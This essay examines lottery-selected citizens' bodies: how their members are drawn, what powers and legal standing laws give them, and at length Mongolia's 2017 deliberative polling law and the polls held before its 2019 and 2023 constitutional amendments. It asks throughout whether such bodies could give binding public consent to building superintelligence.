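# Deliberative polls required by law, permanent citizens' councils, and whether such bodies could authorize superintelligence

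## Citizens chosen by lottery and the powers a law can give them

In a representative democracy, elected politicians and the officials under them take most public decisions. Over the past fifteen years, a few parliaments and city councils have passed laws that also give a role to ordinary residents chosen by lottery, who study an issue together, question experts and report what they think. Some of these laws require such a debate before legislators may change the rules in a given field. Others give the group a permanent place beside an elected chamber. So far the groups have dealt with subjects like housing, nurses' working conditions and medical ethics. Building superintelligence would be a much weightier subject. If it needed public consent, it is an open question whether a law could assign that consent to citizens chosen by lottery. What do the existing laws show about this?

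Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues define it in nearly the same terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and note that many AI laboratories say they aim to build it. Public consent entered the debate in October 2025 with a call for a prohibition, reprinted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The call made "strong public buy-in" one condition for lifting the ban but did not specify how to establish it.

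### Drawing the members

Sortition means choosing the members of a public body by lottery, usually adjusted so that the members resemble the population. The Athenians filled public bodies this way, and the Venetians used lots in choosing their doge. *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* (Chwalisz 2021), a guide written for the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy states), describes the modern version as a two-stage lottery. A public authority first writes to a large number of people picked at random, some of whom volunteer. In the second stage, called stratified selection, the organisers draw the members from among the volunteers, filling quotas for traits such as age, gender, education and place of residence.

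In 2019 the German-speaking Community of Belgium, a region of about 80,000 people, had to fill twelve seats on a new citizens' council from the general population. According to Chwalisz (2019), in *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy*, the organisers sent 1,000 letters, 115 people accepted, and twelve of those were chosen by stratified draw.

Suppose people under 35 make up a quarter of the region but only 10 of the 115 volunteers. A plain lottery would give them one seat on average. A stratified lottery would reserve three for them. Each young volunteer would then have a 30 per cent chance of a seat, and each older volunteer about 9 per cent. The equal chance that advocates of sortition speak of therefore holds only for the invitation. Organisers accept unequal chances in the final draw to get a group that looks like the population.

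The group resembles the population only on the traits in the quotas, though. The 885 people who declined or ignored the letter may well have differed from the 115 who accepted in their interest in politics or trust in government, and a quota for age doesn't correct for that. One remedy is to ask volunteers what they think about the topic and balance the group on their answers. *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (El Herfi, Kies and Paulis, 2025), a study for the Luxembourg parliament, compares eight European schemes and finds only one that does so explicitly, the climate assembly of the Brussels region. It also cites research in which the wider public was less willing to accept an assembly's conclusions when its membership was visibly skewed. A careless draw can therefore weaken a body's authority even if its members reason well.

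### Polls, assemblies and councils

What the members do once they meet varies a great deal. The most tightly scripted format is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. It runs as follows:

1. Pollsters put a questionnaire to a random, representative sample of the public.
2. They invite the respondents to a weekend event and send them a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. The public can read the same briefing.
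3. At the event the participants talk in small groups, each with a trained moderator, and agree on questions they want answered.
4. They put those questions to a plenary session, where experts and politicians with opposing views reply.
5. Everyone answers the original questionnaire again.

Fishkin and Luskin, in *The Academic debate*, describe a version that adds a questionnaire on arrival. The extra questionnaire can help separate the opinions people changed at home, perhaps after reading the briefing, from those they changed at the event.

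A deliberative poll produces a set of percentages. In November 2009, a sample of residents in Poznań, Poland, considered what the city should do with its football stadium after the 2012 European championship. Support for bringing in a private operator rose from 28 to 48 per cent during the event, and support for city financing fell from 27 to 7 per cent. The participants chose among options that the organisers had written, rather than writing a proposal of their own.

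Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the source of those figures, presents such shifts as the conclusions the whole public would reach if it had the chance to become informed. That is a fairly large inference, because the two surveys measure only how far a sample's opinions moved. The results represent the public only if the people who give up a weekend still resemble those who stay at home, and if the briefing and answer options are fair. The account also comes from the method's inventor, Fishkin, and his colleagues, and he has directed or advised all of the more than 150 polls it counts.

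A citizens' assembly instead produces written recommendations, which its members draft together over several sessions. They aim for what Chwalisz calls rough consensus, a proposal that a large share of them can at least live with, and vote when they can't reach it. Drafting together takes time, but it lets members reject the options they are given and write a better one. French national conventions run for six to nine months and German ones for three to five, although the citizens' councils of Vorarlberg, a state in western Austria, usually finish in a day and a half.

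The difference matters for authorization, a formal permission without which an activity stays prohibited, because somebody must eventually answer yes or no. Poll questionnaires are designed to collect such answers. Assemblies are less suited to yes-or-no questions, and the Brussels regional parliament does not let its joint committees of citizens and elected members take them at all. Assemblies are better than polls at working out the conditions to attach to an authorization.

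Unlike polls and assemblies, which dissolve when their work is done, a permanent citizens' council continues to exist while its members rotate. It often has the power to set topics for other assemblies. Permanence gives members time to learn and to use what they learn. For example, a standing panel of 28 residents that advised Toronto's planning department from 2015 to 2017 spent four days in training before it deliberated, then had two years to apply that knowledge. A permanent council can also follow up on its work, because it still exists when the politicians' answer is due. Rotation guards against members serving so long that they become another set of politicians.

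### Five powers, from weakest to strongest

A mandate is a legal rule requiring officials to convene, hear or answer a citizens' body before or after they make a decision. Mandates vary widely in the powers they give these bodies.

At a minimum, a law can require officials to convene the body. In the Australian state of Victoria, the Local Government Act 2020 requires every local council to use "deliberative engagement" when it prepares four planning documents in the year after an election. The Act fixes the occasion and the timing but does not define deliberative engagement, so councils have considerable freedom over what they organise. By late 2021, one firm of practitioners had documented eleven lottery-selected panels in ten municipalities, with a total of 348 members. Elsewhere, people can petition for a body to be convened, and the wording of the law determines whether officials must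 agree. In Gdańsk, Poland, residents can propose an assembly to the mayor with 1,000 signatures, and the mayor must hold one if they collect 5,000. In Brussels, people can request a committee of citizens and parliamentarians with 1,000 signatures, but the parliament decides whether it meets.

A law can also let a citizens' body control its agenda. Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, alone decides when a national citizens' council meets and what it discusses, but in the German-speaking Community of Belgium the permanent council picks the topics. A body with this power can raise a matter that politicians would rather avoid, though it cannot make them act on it.

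A duty to respond goes further by requiring politicians to answer the recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any, but it does not require them to act on any. Ministers in the Brussels region must reply to the climate assembly within three months and again within twelve, and a committee of ten citizens drawn by lot monitors them in the meantime. El Herfi and colleagues report that the government replied publicly to the assembly's first rounds of recommendations but that few concrete measures followed.

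The fourth power is to introduce a bill. The Paris Citizens' Assembly can send the recommendations of a citizens' jury to the city council as a draft local law. The council's elected members can reject it, but they have to vote on the citizens' own text, on the record.

Binding power is stronger than all of these, because officials must carry out the citizens' decision or may not act without it. None of the eight schemes in the Luxembourg study has it, and surveys cited in the study suggest that most citizens prefer assemblies to stay advisory. But citizens would need this power to authorize superintelligence, since under the first four powers a government that has convened the citizens, heard them and answered them may then do as it likes. If the citizens' consent is a condition of building superintelligence, the prohibition must stay in force when they refuse or when they are not convened.

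A citizens' body may have some of these powers without the others. The Bundestag, for instance, gives reasons for its decision on each recommendation from a citizens' council, but no law requires it to convene another council.

### Why put it in law, and in which law

Most citizens' assemblies have had no legal standing. A 2020 OECD survey, with Chwalisz as lead author, gathered 289 cases of deliberation by representative groups of citizens, of which only 14 concerned institutionalised practices. The typical process happened once, on a topic that public authorities had chosen and defined.

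The classic argument for a legal mandate is that without one, politicians choose the topic and the timing, and can stop listening at any point. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate cost around €6 million and began with strong political backing, but the authorities still rejected most of its proposals. Madrid set up an observatory of 49 residents, drawn by lot for an eight-month term, to monitor the municipal government and propose public consultations. The government changed after the observatory's first meeting, and in October 2019 the new council announced that it would abolish the body. Chwalisz concluded that such bodies need a legal basis so that their survival does not depend on the next election. She had helped design the Belgian council and writes as an advocate, but the Luxembourg researchers reached much the same view from their own comparison, finding that schemes that depend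 on the executive are more exposed to political change.

However, these bodies are still experiments, as Chwalisz acknowledges, and making a rule hard to repeal also makes it hard to correct.

How easily politicians can remove a power depends on where it is written, not on how strong it is. Changing a rule generally takes roughly the same procedure as adopting it. Entrenchment means placing a rule where an ordinary later majority cannot repeal or ignore it. In Luxembourg, for example, two-thirds of the members of parliament must approve a constitutional amendment in two votes at least three months apart, although a binding referendum can replace the second vote.

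| Legal source | Example | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Vorarlberg's commitment to promote participatory democracy | A constitutional amendment |
| Statute | The Belgian German-speaking Community's decree of 2019; the Brussels climate ordinance of 2024 | A new law |
| An assembly's own rules | The Brussels committees of citizens and parliamentarians | A change to the rules by the same parliament |
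| Executive order | Vorarlberg's 2013 directive on how to run citizens' councils | A decision of the government |
| One-off resolution | The Bundestag's citizens' councils | Nothing; the next council needs a new resolution |

Vorarlberg appears twice in the table because its mandate is split between the state constitution and a government directive. The constitution protects the principle of participation in a single general sentence. The directive sets the procedure for convening a council, but it binds only the administration, and the government can rewrite it. So the scheme with the highest legal rank in the table guarantees rather little. Paris is close to the opposite case, with an unusually strong power that rests on a regulation the city council adopted by majority vote. A mandate over superintelligence would need both strong powers and high legal rank, and none of these examples has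 both.

Even a statute does not ensure that a citizens' assembly will be used. The Brussels parliament wrote the permanent climate assembly into law in March 2024. Regional elections followed a few months later, and in October 2025 El Herfi and colleagues wrote that the assembly was not yet fully established and that its future was uncertain.

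## Mongolia's 2017 law and the first poll held under it

In February 2017 Mongolia became the first country to write the deliberative poll into national law. Before parliament changes certain constitutional provisions, a random sample of citizens has to deliberate on the change. This resembles what citizens' authorization of superintelligence would need, in that the decision is momentous and deliberation is compulsory. But the legal text is narrower than most descriptions of it, and it gives citizens no way to stop an amendment they dislike.

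The idea grew out of a city plan. In December 2015, 317 residents of the capital, Ulaanbaatar, spent two days rating fourteen infrastructure projects. Support for eight of them changed significantly. The city then adopted a binding action plan that included all fourteen in the residents' order. Adequate heating for schools came first, and work on it soon followed. This was a fairly easy test of the method, because the residents only ranked the projects and no politician lost a project.

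Gombojav Zandanshatar, a member of parliament and a senior adviser to Fishkin's research centre at Stanford, then proposed a national law. Parliament passed the Law on Deliberative Polling on 9 February 2017 and on the same day amended its law on how to change the constitution.

The ruling Mongolian People's Party had enough seats to amend the constitution on its own. It had won 65 of the 76 seats in 2016 with 45 per cent of the vote, as the law professor Munkhsaikhan Odonkhuu (2017) explains in *Mongolia's (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform*. An amendment takes three-quarters of all members, which then meant 57. The party's manifesto had promised to amend the constitution after "asking the people", but did not specify whether that meant a deliberative poll, a public discussion, a referendum or some mixture of them.

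### What the two laws require

The Law on Deliberative Polling covers more than the constitution. Badnaa (2025), in *Legal framework for citizen participation*, sets out its main articles. Article 5 lists eight principles, including independence and equal access to information from many sides. Article 6 makes a poll compulsory in three situations:

- to determine the grounds and need for parliament to consider amending the constitution;
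- for projects that a local development fund pays for;
- for the planning of parks and other public green space in towns.

Authorities may hold polls on other subjects. Residents can also request one, and the authority must consider the request and decide on it but does not have to grant it.

Article 6 does not single out any provisions of the constitution. This is probably why people often summarize the law as requiring a poll for every amendment, as the website ConstitutionNet does in its digest of an article by Naran and Koenig.

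Parliament's law on amending the constitution, *Монгол Улсын Үндсэн хуульд нэмэлт, өөрчлөлт оруулах журмын тухай* (2010), is more specific. Article 5.3.3, added in February 2017, requires a deliberative poll on amendments to Articles 5(4), 20, 30(1) and 41(1) of the constitution. Under Article 5.3.4, if the poll supports amending the constitution on those matters, parliament must take up the question and, if necessary, form a working group to draft a bill.

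Legalinfo.mn's *The Constitution of Mongolia* (1992) gives the four provisions in English. All are short statements of principle. The details politicians usually argue over are in neighbouring provisions, which Article 5.3.3 does not list.

| Provision that requires a poll | What it covers | Related rule outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(4) | The state's role in regulating the economy | Forms of property and owners' rights, Article 5(1) to 5(3) |
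| Article 20 | Parliament as the highest organ of state power and the only legislature | The number of chambers and members, Article 21 |
| Article 30(1) | The president as head of state and symbol of national unity | Who may be president and for how long, Article 30(2) |
| Article 41(1) | The prime minister's leadership of the government and responsibility to parliament | How ministers are appointed, Article 39 |

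Read literally, the procedure law does not require a poll before parliament lengthens the president's term. The second chamber discussed in 2017 is a different case, because it would have created a new supreme body and given lawmaking to another body, changing both Article 20 and Article 21.

The two laws are consistent if Article 6 of the polling law establishes the poll and Article 5.3.3 of the procedure law specifies which amendments need one. Parliament cited both articles when it called the first poll. A lawyer could instead argue that Article 6 applies independently and covers every amendment. Even then, the duty to take the matter up would apply only to the four listed provisions, because Article 5.3.4 refers back to that list.

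This duty also requires less of parliament than it seems to. Under the procedure law, parliament cannot debate an amendment until the president, the government or a member of parliament submits a draft. The draft fails at the first reading unless two-thirds of the members present vote to continue. Parliament could therefore take up a change that citizens support, hold one debate and drop it.

If the citizens oppose a change, Article 5.3.4 does not apply, and parliament may still go ahead with it. The article also sets no percentage threshold for support.

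The procedure law lets voters veto an amendment through a referendum. Parliament can put an amendment to the people by a vote of two-thirds of all its members. If most registered voters take part and most of those approve, the amendment passes and parliament may not alter it. If turnout falls short or the majority refuses, parliament may not consider the matter again for eight years. A law on superintelligence could use this clause as a model because, unlike the provisions on the deliberative poll, it states the effect of a rejection and how long it lasts.

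### A contradiction, and weak enforcement

The procedure law also appears to contain a drafting error. Article 5.2.2 lists provisions of the constitution that nobody may amend, and in parliament's published copy the list includes Articles 20 and 30(1). But Article 5.3.3 requires a poll on four provisions, including these two. Read literally, the law would require citizens to deliberate about changes it forbids.

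Parliament changed Article 5.2.2 on the day it added the poll. Its list now leaves out Articles 5(4) and 41(1) but includes Articles 5(1) to 5(3) and 41(2). Perhaps the drafters meant to free all four provisions for amendment but freed only two. They may have corrected the list later, since the state gazette of 24 May 2017 includes a further change to the procedure law that parliament's copy does not record. The poll could also be read as an exception to the ban, but nothing in either article creates one.

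Enforcement is a more serious weakness. Article 1.2 treats any attempt to amend the constitution outside the procedure as an offence against the constitutional order. In practice, enforcement depends largely on an amendment's sponsors, who must write and attach their own explanation of how the draft respects the principles in Article 5, including public participation. The president can veto an amendment for contradicting the constitution, but not for skipping a poll, because the constitution does not require one.

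The requirement also rests on an ordinary statute, so parliament can change it without the three-quarters majority needed to amend the constitution. In the summer of 2017, parliament showed how easily it can change a procedural law. The working group that drafted amendments after the first poll wanted a referendum on 26 June, alongside the presidential election, but the law on referendums required 65 days' notice and that deadline had passed. According to Odonkhuu, parliament cut the period to 21 days on 2 June. It dropped the referendum plan only after critics objected that three weeks was too short for voters to learn what the amendments contained.

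### Who set the agenda

Parliament called the first poll in Resolution 24 of 7 April 2017, published as *Монгол Улсын Үндсэн хуульд нэмэлт, өөрчлөлт оруулах асуудлаар анхдугаар зөвлөлдөх санал асуулга* (2017). The resolution set the event for 29 and 30 April, 22 days later, with a budget of 250 million tögrög. It also named the eight members of a Deliberative Council, the body that develops the questions, nominates the experts and reports the results. The members included a former foreign minister, a law professor, the president of the chamber of commerce and the head abbot of the Gandantegchinlen monastery. None of the eight is listed as a serving member of parliament.

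An annex fixed six themes and broke most of them into specific proposals. They ranged well beyond the four provisions in Article 5.3.3:

1. The balance between parliament and government, including a right for the prime minister to choose ministers and a cap on how many ministers may sit in parliament.
2. The president's powers, with a single six-year term and election by members of parliament and local councillors.
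3. A professional civil service under an independent council.
4. Provinces, cities and local government.
5. Accountability and justice, including a new constitutional body to discipline officials and clearer principles for appointing judges.
6. A parliament with two chambers.

Several themes were worded in ways that favored the proposals under them. For instance, the proposals on the presidency came under a heading about strengthening national unity. The sixth theme was more neutral and called only for an open discussion of a second chamber.

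### The weekend of April 2017

*Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia* (Fishkin and Zandanshatar, 2017) gives the fullest account of the poll. The National Statistical Office randomly chose 1,568 households across the country and one adult in each. Interviewers completed 1,515 first interviews, a response rate of 96 per cent. The organisers then invited 785 of those people to the capital, and 669 attended the whole weekend. Some reports give other totals. For example, the Mongolian Embassy's *Consultation on Amending Constitution Takes Place* (2017) puts attendance at 785, which was the number invited.

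An attendance rate of 85 per cent is very high. In the Belgian draw described earlier, fewer than 12 per cent of the people who received a letter volunteered. Travel was also much harder in Mongolia. Many people need a full day on a bus to reach Ulaanbaatar, often over unpaved roads, according to The Asia Foundation's *Deliberative Polling and the Future of Mongolia's Constitution* (2017). The usual worry that only political enthusiasts turn up therefore applies less here than in most cases in the literature.

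Fishkin and Zandanshatar add that every adult in effect had an equal chance of selection, but this is not quite true of the procedure they describe. If statisticians pick households with equal probability and then one adult from each, a person living alone is twice as likely to be chosen as someone in a household of two adults. Pollsters often correct for this by weighting the answers. The error is probably small compared with those a low response rate can cause.

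Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strong opposition) to 10 (strong support). The share who favoured a second chamber fell from 61 per cent before the weekend to 30 per cent afterwards. Their answers to other questions suggest why. The share who thought a second chamber would oversee the first effectively fell from 70 to 38 per cent, and the share who expected the same parties to control both chambers rose from 43 to 59 per cent. More people also came to think that a second chamber would create too many politicians.

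Support for a single six-year presidential term fell from 61.5 to 41 per cent. In a separate question, support for letting members of parliament and local councillors elect the president went from 36 to 33 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant. Support for letting the prime minister appoint and dismiss ministers rose from 57 to 73 per cent. This was one of the ten most popular proposals. The other nine concerned clean and competent government, mainly through protections for civil servants and judges, and many of them had been popular from the start.

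These shifts are large, and the change in people's view of the arguments makes it plausible that they were responding to the discussion. A comparison group would have strengthened the case. The organisers surveyed 730 people they did not invite, and interviewing them again would have shown how far opinion moved over the same weeks without the event, but Fishkin and Zandanshatar report no second interview.

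### The dispute over fairness

The Deliberative Council sent its recommendations to parliament on 3 May. Two days later the speaker set up a working group of 26 members from the majority and minority parties. The group was free to change or reject the Council's proposals, and its draft was ready on 25 May.

Odonkhuu published his critique in June 2017. He welcomed the idea of the poll but argued that, without safeguards, such a process could simply lend legitimacy to whoever was already pushing for the reforms. Fishkin and Zandanshatar, who replied in September, were both insiders. Fishkin had invented the method and ran the centre that advised the statisticians, and Zandanshatar sat in the parliament that called the poll.

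Odonkhuu's most basic complaint was that the majority party appointed all the members of the Deliberative Council and chose all the themes in advance, including ideas that had barely figured in Mongolian politics. The law requires Council members to be independent professionals, but Odonkhuu found no adequate protection for their independence. Fishkin and Zandanshatar do not answer this directly. Elsewhere in their article, they say that two cross-party working groups prepared the initial agenda after wide public consultation, and that the Council had final authority over the process. Both statements may be true, but the complaint stands because Resolution 24 shows that parliament approved the themes and the membership, and one party held 85 per cent of its seats.

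Control of the agenda let the majority decide what participants discussed, but the results count against the stronger suspicion that it got the answers it wanted. Participants rejected indirect presidential election, whose main supporters were members of the People's Party. They also rejected the second chamber, whose most prominent supporters were members of the opposition Democratic Party.

The two sides disagree about when participants received the briefing booklet and what it contained. Odonkhuu wrote that it reached them only on the day of the second survey, and he counted five pages of arguments for a new constitutional body called the State Control Organization, against one or two pages for each of the other thirteen issues. The reply is that virtually everyone received the booklet before the weekend or on arrival, and that moderators and participants used it throughout. Fishkin and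 Zandanshatar add that it ran to 59 pages and that each of the eighteen proposals had a page with arguments for and against side by side.

The booklet's side-by-side pages are a good answer to the charge that it left out opposing arguments. Its total length doesn't show whether it favoured one proposal over the rest. Fishkin and Zandanshatar quote Odonkhuu as implying that the whole booklet had about seven pages, but the sentence in the current version of the article is worded differently and doesn't imply this. They also don't address the complaint that nearly all the experts who spoke about the civil service favoured putting its council into the constitution. Getting the booklet "on arrival" may well have left some people only a night or two to read 59 pages.

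Odonkhuu also objected to leading questions. One of his examples asked whether the current system for disciplining senior officials worked well, and then what people thought of a constitutional body for accountability. Since many Mongolians distrust their officials, he expected them to support such a body. Another example asked about the need to "clarify" the principles for appointing judges, which is hard to oppose. Fishkin and Zandanshatar replied that two of the questions he quoted were not in the questionnaire and that he left out the introduction to a third. They described two standard formats, the scale from 0 to 10 and a scale from 1 to 7 with opposing views at either end.

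This is the best part of the reply, because the formats are reasonable and a critic should quote a questionnaire exactly. But a proposal can still be vague when people rate it on a neutral scale. Odonkhuu's phrase about judges closely matches an item in Resolution 24, so the vague wording was on parliament's agenda, whatever the final questionnaire contained.

That vagueness mattered when the working group began drafting. Participants had agreed that the principles for appointing judges should be clearer. The group then proposed that parliament, instead of the president, should approve Supreme Court judges. It also used general support for accountability to justify the State Control Organization, although the Deliberative Council had reported that participants had learned about "means and mechanisms rather than establishing a constitutional organization". Odonkhuu feared that such a body,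 with powers left to ordinary law, could interfere with all three branches of government. Fishkin and Zandanshatar do not reply to this point, which I think is the most damaging one.

Participants rated the weekend highly, with 89 per cent finding it valuable and 96 per cent agreeing that their moderator gave everyone a chance to take part. Fewer, 68 per cent, agreed that the moderator tried to make sure opposing arguments were considered, and 17 per cent (about 115 people, if everyone answered) thought the moderator sometimes pushed a personal view. These ratings are good evidence about courtesy and organisation but weaker evidence of balance, because participants cannot easily notice an argument that nobody presented.

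The same problem would arise with superintelligence. A sample of citizens might support development "with adequate safeguards", and officials could then decide what counts as adequate. To prevent this, the citizens would have to vote on the text of the permission, or on a draft returned to them after politicians had finished revising it, but the Mongolian law doesn't provide for either kind of vote.

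### What reached the constitution in 2019

The reform then stalled. Parliament invited public comments on the draft from 5 June to 10 September 2017 but did not put the text online until 14 June. In July the ruling party's candidate lost the presidential election, and soon afterwards the prime minister lost a confidence vote. Consultation continued, and Burenbayar (2020), in *Mongolia amends its 1992 democratic Constitution for the second time*, mentions seminars and discussions in all 21 provinces.

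On 6 June 2019, 62 members of parliament submitted a new bill. The plenary minutes, *Нэгдсэн хуралдааны тэмдэглэл* (2019), record its third reading on 14 November. Parliament adopted the amendments that day, more than two and a half years after the poll.

| Proposal | Support before and after deliberation | Outcome in November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Second chamber | 61% to 30% | Dropped; parliament kept one chamber |
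| Election of the president by members of parliament and local councillors | 36% to 33% | Dropped; voters still elect the president |
| Single six-year presidential term | 61.5% to 41% | Adopted |
| Prime minister appoints and dismisses ministers | 57% to 73% | Adopted |

Three of the four outcomes match the poll, but the presidential term does not. In 2017 Fishkin and Zandanshatar treated the term and indirect election as two parts of one proposal, which the poll appeared to have screened out. Parliament later separated them, keeping direct election but replacing the four-year term, which a president could serve twice, with a single six-year term. Support for the longer term fell by 20 points even though the questionnaire asked about it separately, which is evidence against the argument that people disliked it mainly because they associated it with indirect election.

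Parliament did not violate the text of the procedure law. The length of the term is set in Article 30(2), which is not on the list in Article 5.3.3. Even if it were, a negative poll result would have had no legal effect.

The three matching outcomes also differ in how well they show the poll's influence. The prime minister's power over ministers was already on the majority's agenda, so its adoption is little evidence of influence. The second chamber was mostly the opposition's idea, and the majority gave up little by dropping it. Indirect election is the best example of restraint, since the ruling party wanted it and had the seats to pass it but did not. But only 36 per cent of the sample supported it before deliberating, so an ordinary survey would also have shown the party that it was unpopular.

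The final text also dropped the 2017 draft's State Control Organization and kept the president's right to propose laws, which the draft would have removed. It still capped the number of ministers who could sit in parliament, but changed the limit from a third of the cabinet to the prime minister and four others.

Parliament also added rules that none of the six themes had covered. According to Badnaa, a new political party now needs the support of at least one per cent of eligible voters. Parliament also wrote the conditions for a valid referendum into the constitution, where only a three-quarters majority or another referendum can change them. The deliberative poll stayed in ordinary law, without that protection.

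## Mongolia since 2019: amendments outside the mandate and a disputed reading of a poll

Mongolia has amended its constitution twice more since 2019, in August 2022 and May 2023. Parliament held no deliberative poll before the first amendment. It held one before the second, though the law probably did not require it, and the participants' answers have been interpreted in two quite different ways.

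Few people expected further amendments so soon. The 2019 amendments took effect only a month before the election of June 2020, in which the Mongolian People's Party again won enough seats (62 of 76) to amend the constitution alone. Odonkhuu's *Will Recent Constitutional Amendments Promote Political Pluralism in Mongolia?* describes how opinion then split three ways. Some people wanted no amendments until parliament had passed all the laws needed to carry out the 2019 reforms and had watched their effects for five to eight years. Others wanted a few limited changes. A third group wanted a drastic revision, such as a second chamber, election of the president by parliament, or a presidential system. Participants in the first poll had rejected a second chamber and indirect election of the president in 2017, but both ideas were soon under discussion again.

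In June 2022, 21 of the 36 registered parties signed a declaration listing thirteen possible amendments. A week later, parliament backed limited changes.

### Ten days in August 2022

One of the 2019 amendments had allowed only the prime minister and up to four other ministers to sit in parliament. On 15 August 2022 the Constitutional Court struck down that limit, the second sentence of Article 39.1. The Court had previously held that it could review only how parliament adopted an amendment, not its content. This time it relied on the "basic structure" doctrine, which lets judges strike down an amendment that damages the constitution's fundamental design. Lawyers, constitutional scholars and former members of the assembly that wrote the 1992 constitution heavily criticised the judgment.

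On 24 August parliament added a special procedure to its law on amending the constitution, for repealing clauses that the Court has struck down. The official text, which parliament publishes under its Mongolian name, Монгол Улсын Их Хурал, still demands the votes of three-quarters of all members. But it cuts the number of readings from three to two and lets parliament set aside other safeguards:

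- the ban on amending the constitution again on the same matter within eight years;
- the sponsor's duty to attach an explanation of how the draft respects the law's principles, and to seek the opinions of the president, the government and other bodies;
- the minimum of seven working days between readings.

Parliament used the new procedure the next day, 25 August, to annul the sentence. It also changed the laws on the Constitutional Court so that the Court can no longer review constitutional amendments. The procedure applies only after the Court has struck down part of the constitution, so parliament may never be able to use it again. Prime Minister Luvsannamsrain Oyun-Erdene then enlarged the cabinet from 16 ministers to 20. Fourteen of the 20 kept their seats in parliament; the old limit would have allowed five.

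Parliament held no deliberative poll on any of this. In *Deliberative Polling "Fosters Peace and Instigates Positive Change Among People of Mongolia"*, Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, which houses Fishkin's laboratory, counts the February 2023 poll as Mongolia's second national one, after the 2017 poll. Parliament hardly had time to hold one in August 2022. The first poll had taken 22 days from parliament's resolution to the event, and only ten days separated the judgment from the repeal.

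Parliament broke the polling law on the broader reading, under which the law covers every amendment, but not on the narrower one, because Article 39.1 is not among the four provisions that require a poll. The special procedure is no defence, because it does not set aside Article 5 of the procedure law, which contains the duty to hold polls and the general duty to involve citizens at every stage. Article 5 also requires parliament to leave enough time between readings for people to comment. Parliament could hardly have done that when it repealed the clause a day after creating the procedure.

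A cap on ministers in parliament had been on the agenda of the 2017 poll, so citizens had deliberated about the idea before it entered the constitution, but they had no part in its removal. A defender of parliament could fairly say about the repeal itself that the Court had already decided the matter and parliament was only tidying the text. Still, if a parliament could rewrite the procedure for authorizing superintelligence by ordinary statute, it could suspend the citizens' part in the same way, even a day before it wanted to act.

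### A poll on "national priority issues"

Parliament also passed Resolution No. 54 that August, ordering the government to draft constitutional amendments on the number of members and the electoral system. The government was therefore already responsible for drafting amendments on both subjects of the 2023 amendment four months before parliament decided to consult citizens.

It did so on 22 December 2022, in Resolution No. 80. Parliament named the poll "Deliberate and Resolve" and gave it the aim of identifying and ranking national priorities and building consensus on solutions (State Great Hural, 2022). The resolution does not mention amending the constitution. Its legal basis includes Article 6.3 of the Law on Deliberative Polling. For the 2017 poll, parliament had cited Article 6.1.1 of that law and Article 5.3.3 of the procedure law, the two clauses that make a poll on the constitution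 compulsory (Монгол Улсын Их Хурал). Article 6.3 is probably the clause that lets authorities hold polls on other subjects if they wish.

Parliament must take up an amendment that citizens support only if the poll took place under Article 6.1.1 and concerned one of the four listed provisions. The 2023 poll met neither condition, because the eventual amendment changed Article 21.1, on the composition of parliament. Parliament could therefore have ignored the results without breaking the law.

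Preparations were more thorough than in 2017. Fifty-four days passed between the resolution and the event. Parliament's secretariat held a research conference with 120 participants, and on 11 January 2023 a national meeting of 630 people produced 358 proposals. The prime minister told the meeting he was open to leaving the constitution alone, amending it slightly or revising it drastically. Parliament then set up an eleven-member Deliberative Council drawn from research, business and non-governmental organisations.

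The Council drafted 57 questions and discussed them with parliament's Standing Committee on State Structure. The committee recommended fewer questions, changed some wording and asked for a new question on a complete revision of the constitution. Drawing on these proposals and others from civil society, the Council sent 22 questions to the National Statistical Office under four themes: civil and political rights, parliamentary democracy, the economy and social issues.

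Cutting the list was reasonable, since nobody can discuss 57 questions properly in two days. The extra question also didn't help politicians who wanted a new constitution, because participants rejected the idea. Still, Resolution No. 80 had already assigned the same committee and the secretariat to form the working group that selected the Council's members. Stanford's account describes the Council as an independent, non-partisan body that screened the topics, but omits the committee's role. Odonkhuu does not list the questions that were removed or the wording that changed, so it is unclear whether the committee influenced the question that later caused the most trouble.

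On 26 January, interviewers began surveying 1,570 people randomly selected from all 21 provinces and the capital's nine districts. About half of them, 795 by Odonkhuu's count, met in the parliament building on 14 and 15 February. The State Great Hural's *Commencement of the Deliberative Meetings* (2023) gives the number as more than 800. Participants received a written explanation of all 22 questions, and their session with the experts aired live on television. The Council sent parliament 22 recommendations on 17 February.

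### What participants meant by representation

Only four of the recommendations concerned the constitution. According to Odonkhuu, most participants opposed both a complete revision and frequent amendments. They wanted parliament to quickly pass the laws needed to carry out the 2019 reforms. Parliament had not yet passed 15 of these 30 laws, including those on the president, political parties, and cities and towns.

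Participants also supported strengthening representative democracy by increasing parliament's capacity to represent citizens, and they supported an electoral system that combined district seats with proportional representation. The authorities treated these answers as support for amending the constitution and took "capacity to represent citizens" to mean more members of parliament. Odonkhuu objects that the phrase could just as well mean more women and young people in parliament, less money in politics, a better electoral system or votes for Mongolians abroad.

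The Stanford account has no such ambiguity. It describes the first proposal as one to expand parliament to improve its capacity to represent the public. It reports that, among participants who had an opinion, 82 per cent supported this proposal and 71 per cent supported the mixed electoral system. Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia* gives the same figures and calls the two results a clear basis for the amendment.

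Which account is right depends largely on the wording participants saw. Both versions include capacity to represent, but only Stanford's includes the size of parliament, which may have come from the written explanation or from officials afterwards. If participants read in the explanation that greater capacity meant more seats, Stanford's summary is fair. Otherwise, officials turned a general wish into a specific reform, much as the 2017 working group did with the wish for clearer rules on appointing judges. Even in Stanford's version, 82 per cent supported enlarging parliament, with no size specified.

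The percentages leave out everyone without an opinion. If a fifth of the 795 participants had none, 82 per cent of the rest would be about 522 people, or 66 per cent of the whole group, which is still a large majority. Both Stanford pages give only the final figures, so they do not show whether the deliberation changed anyone's mind about either proposal.

A person could support a mixed electoral system without supporting a constitutional amendment. In June 2022 the Constitutional Court had overruled its own 2016 judgment against proportional representation and left the choice of system to parliament, so parliament could have introduced a mixed system by ordinary law. There was still a good reason to put the mixed system in the constitution, because ruling parties had repeatedly changed the electoral system shortly before an election and would then be unable to abolish it by statute.

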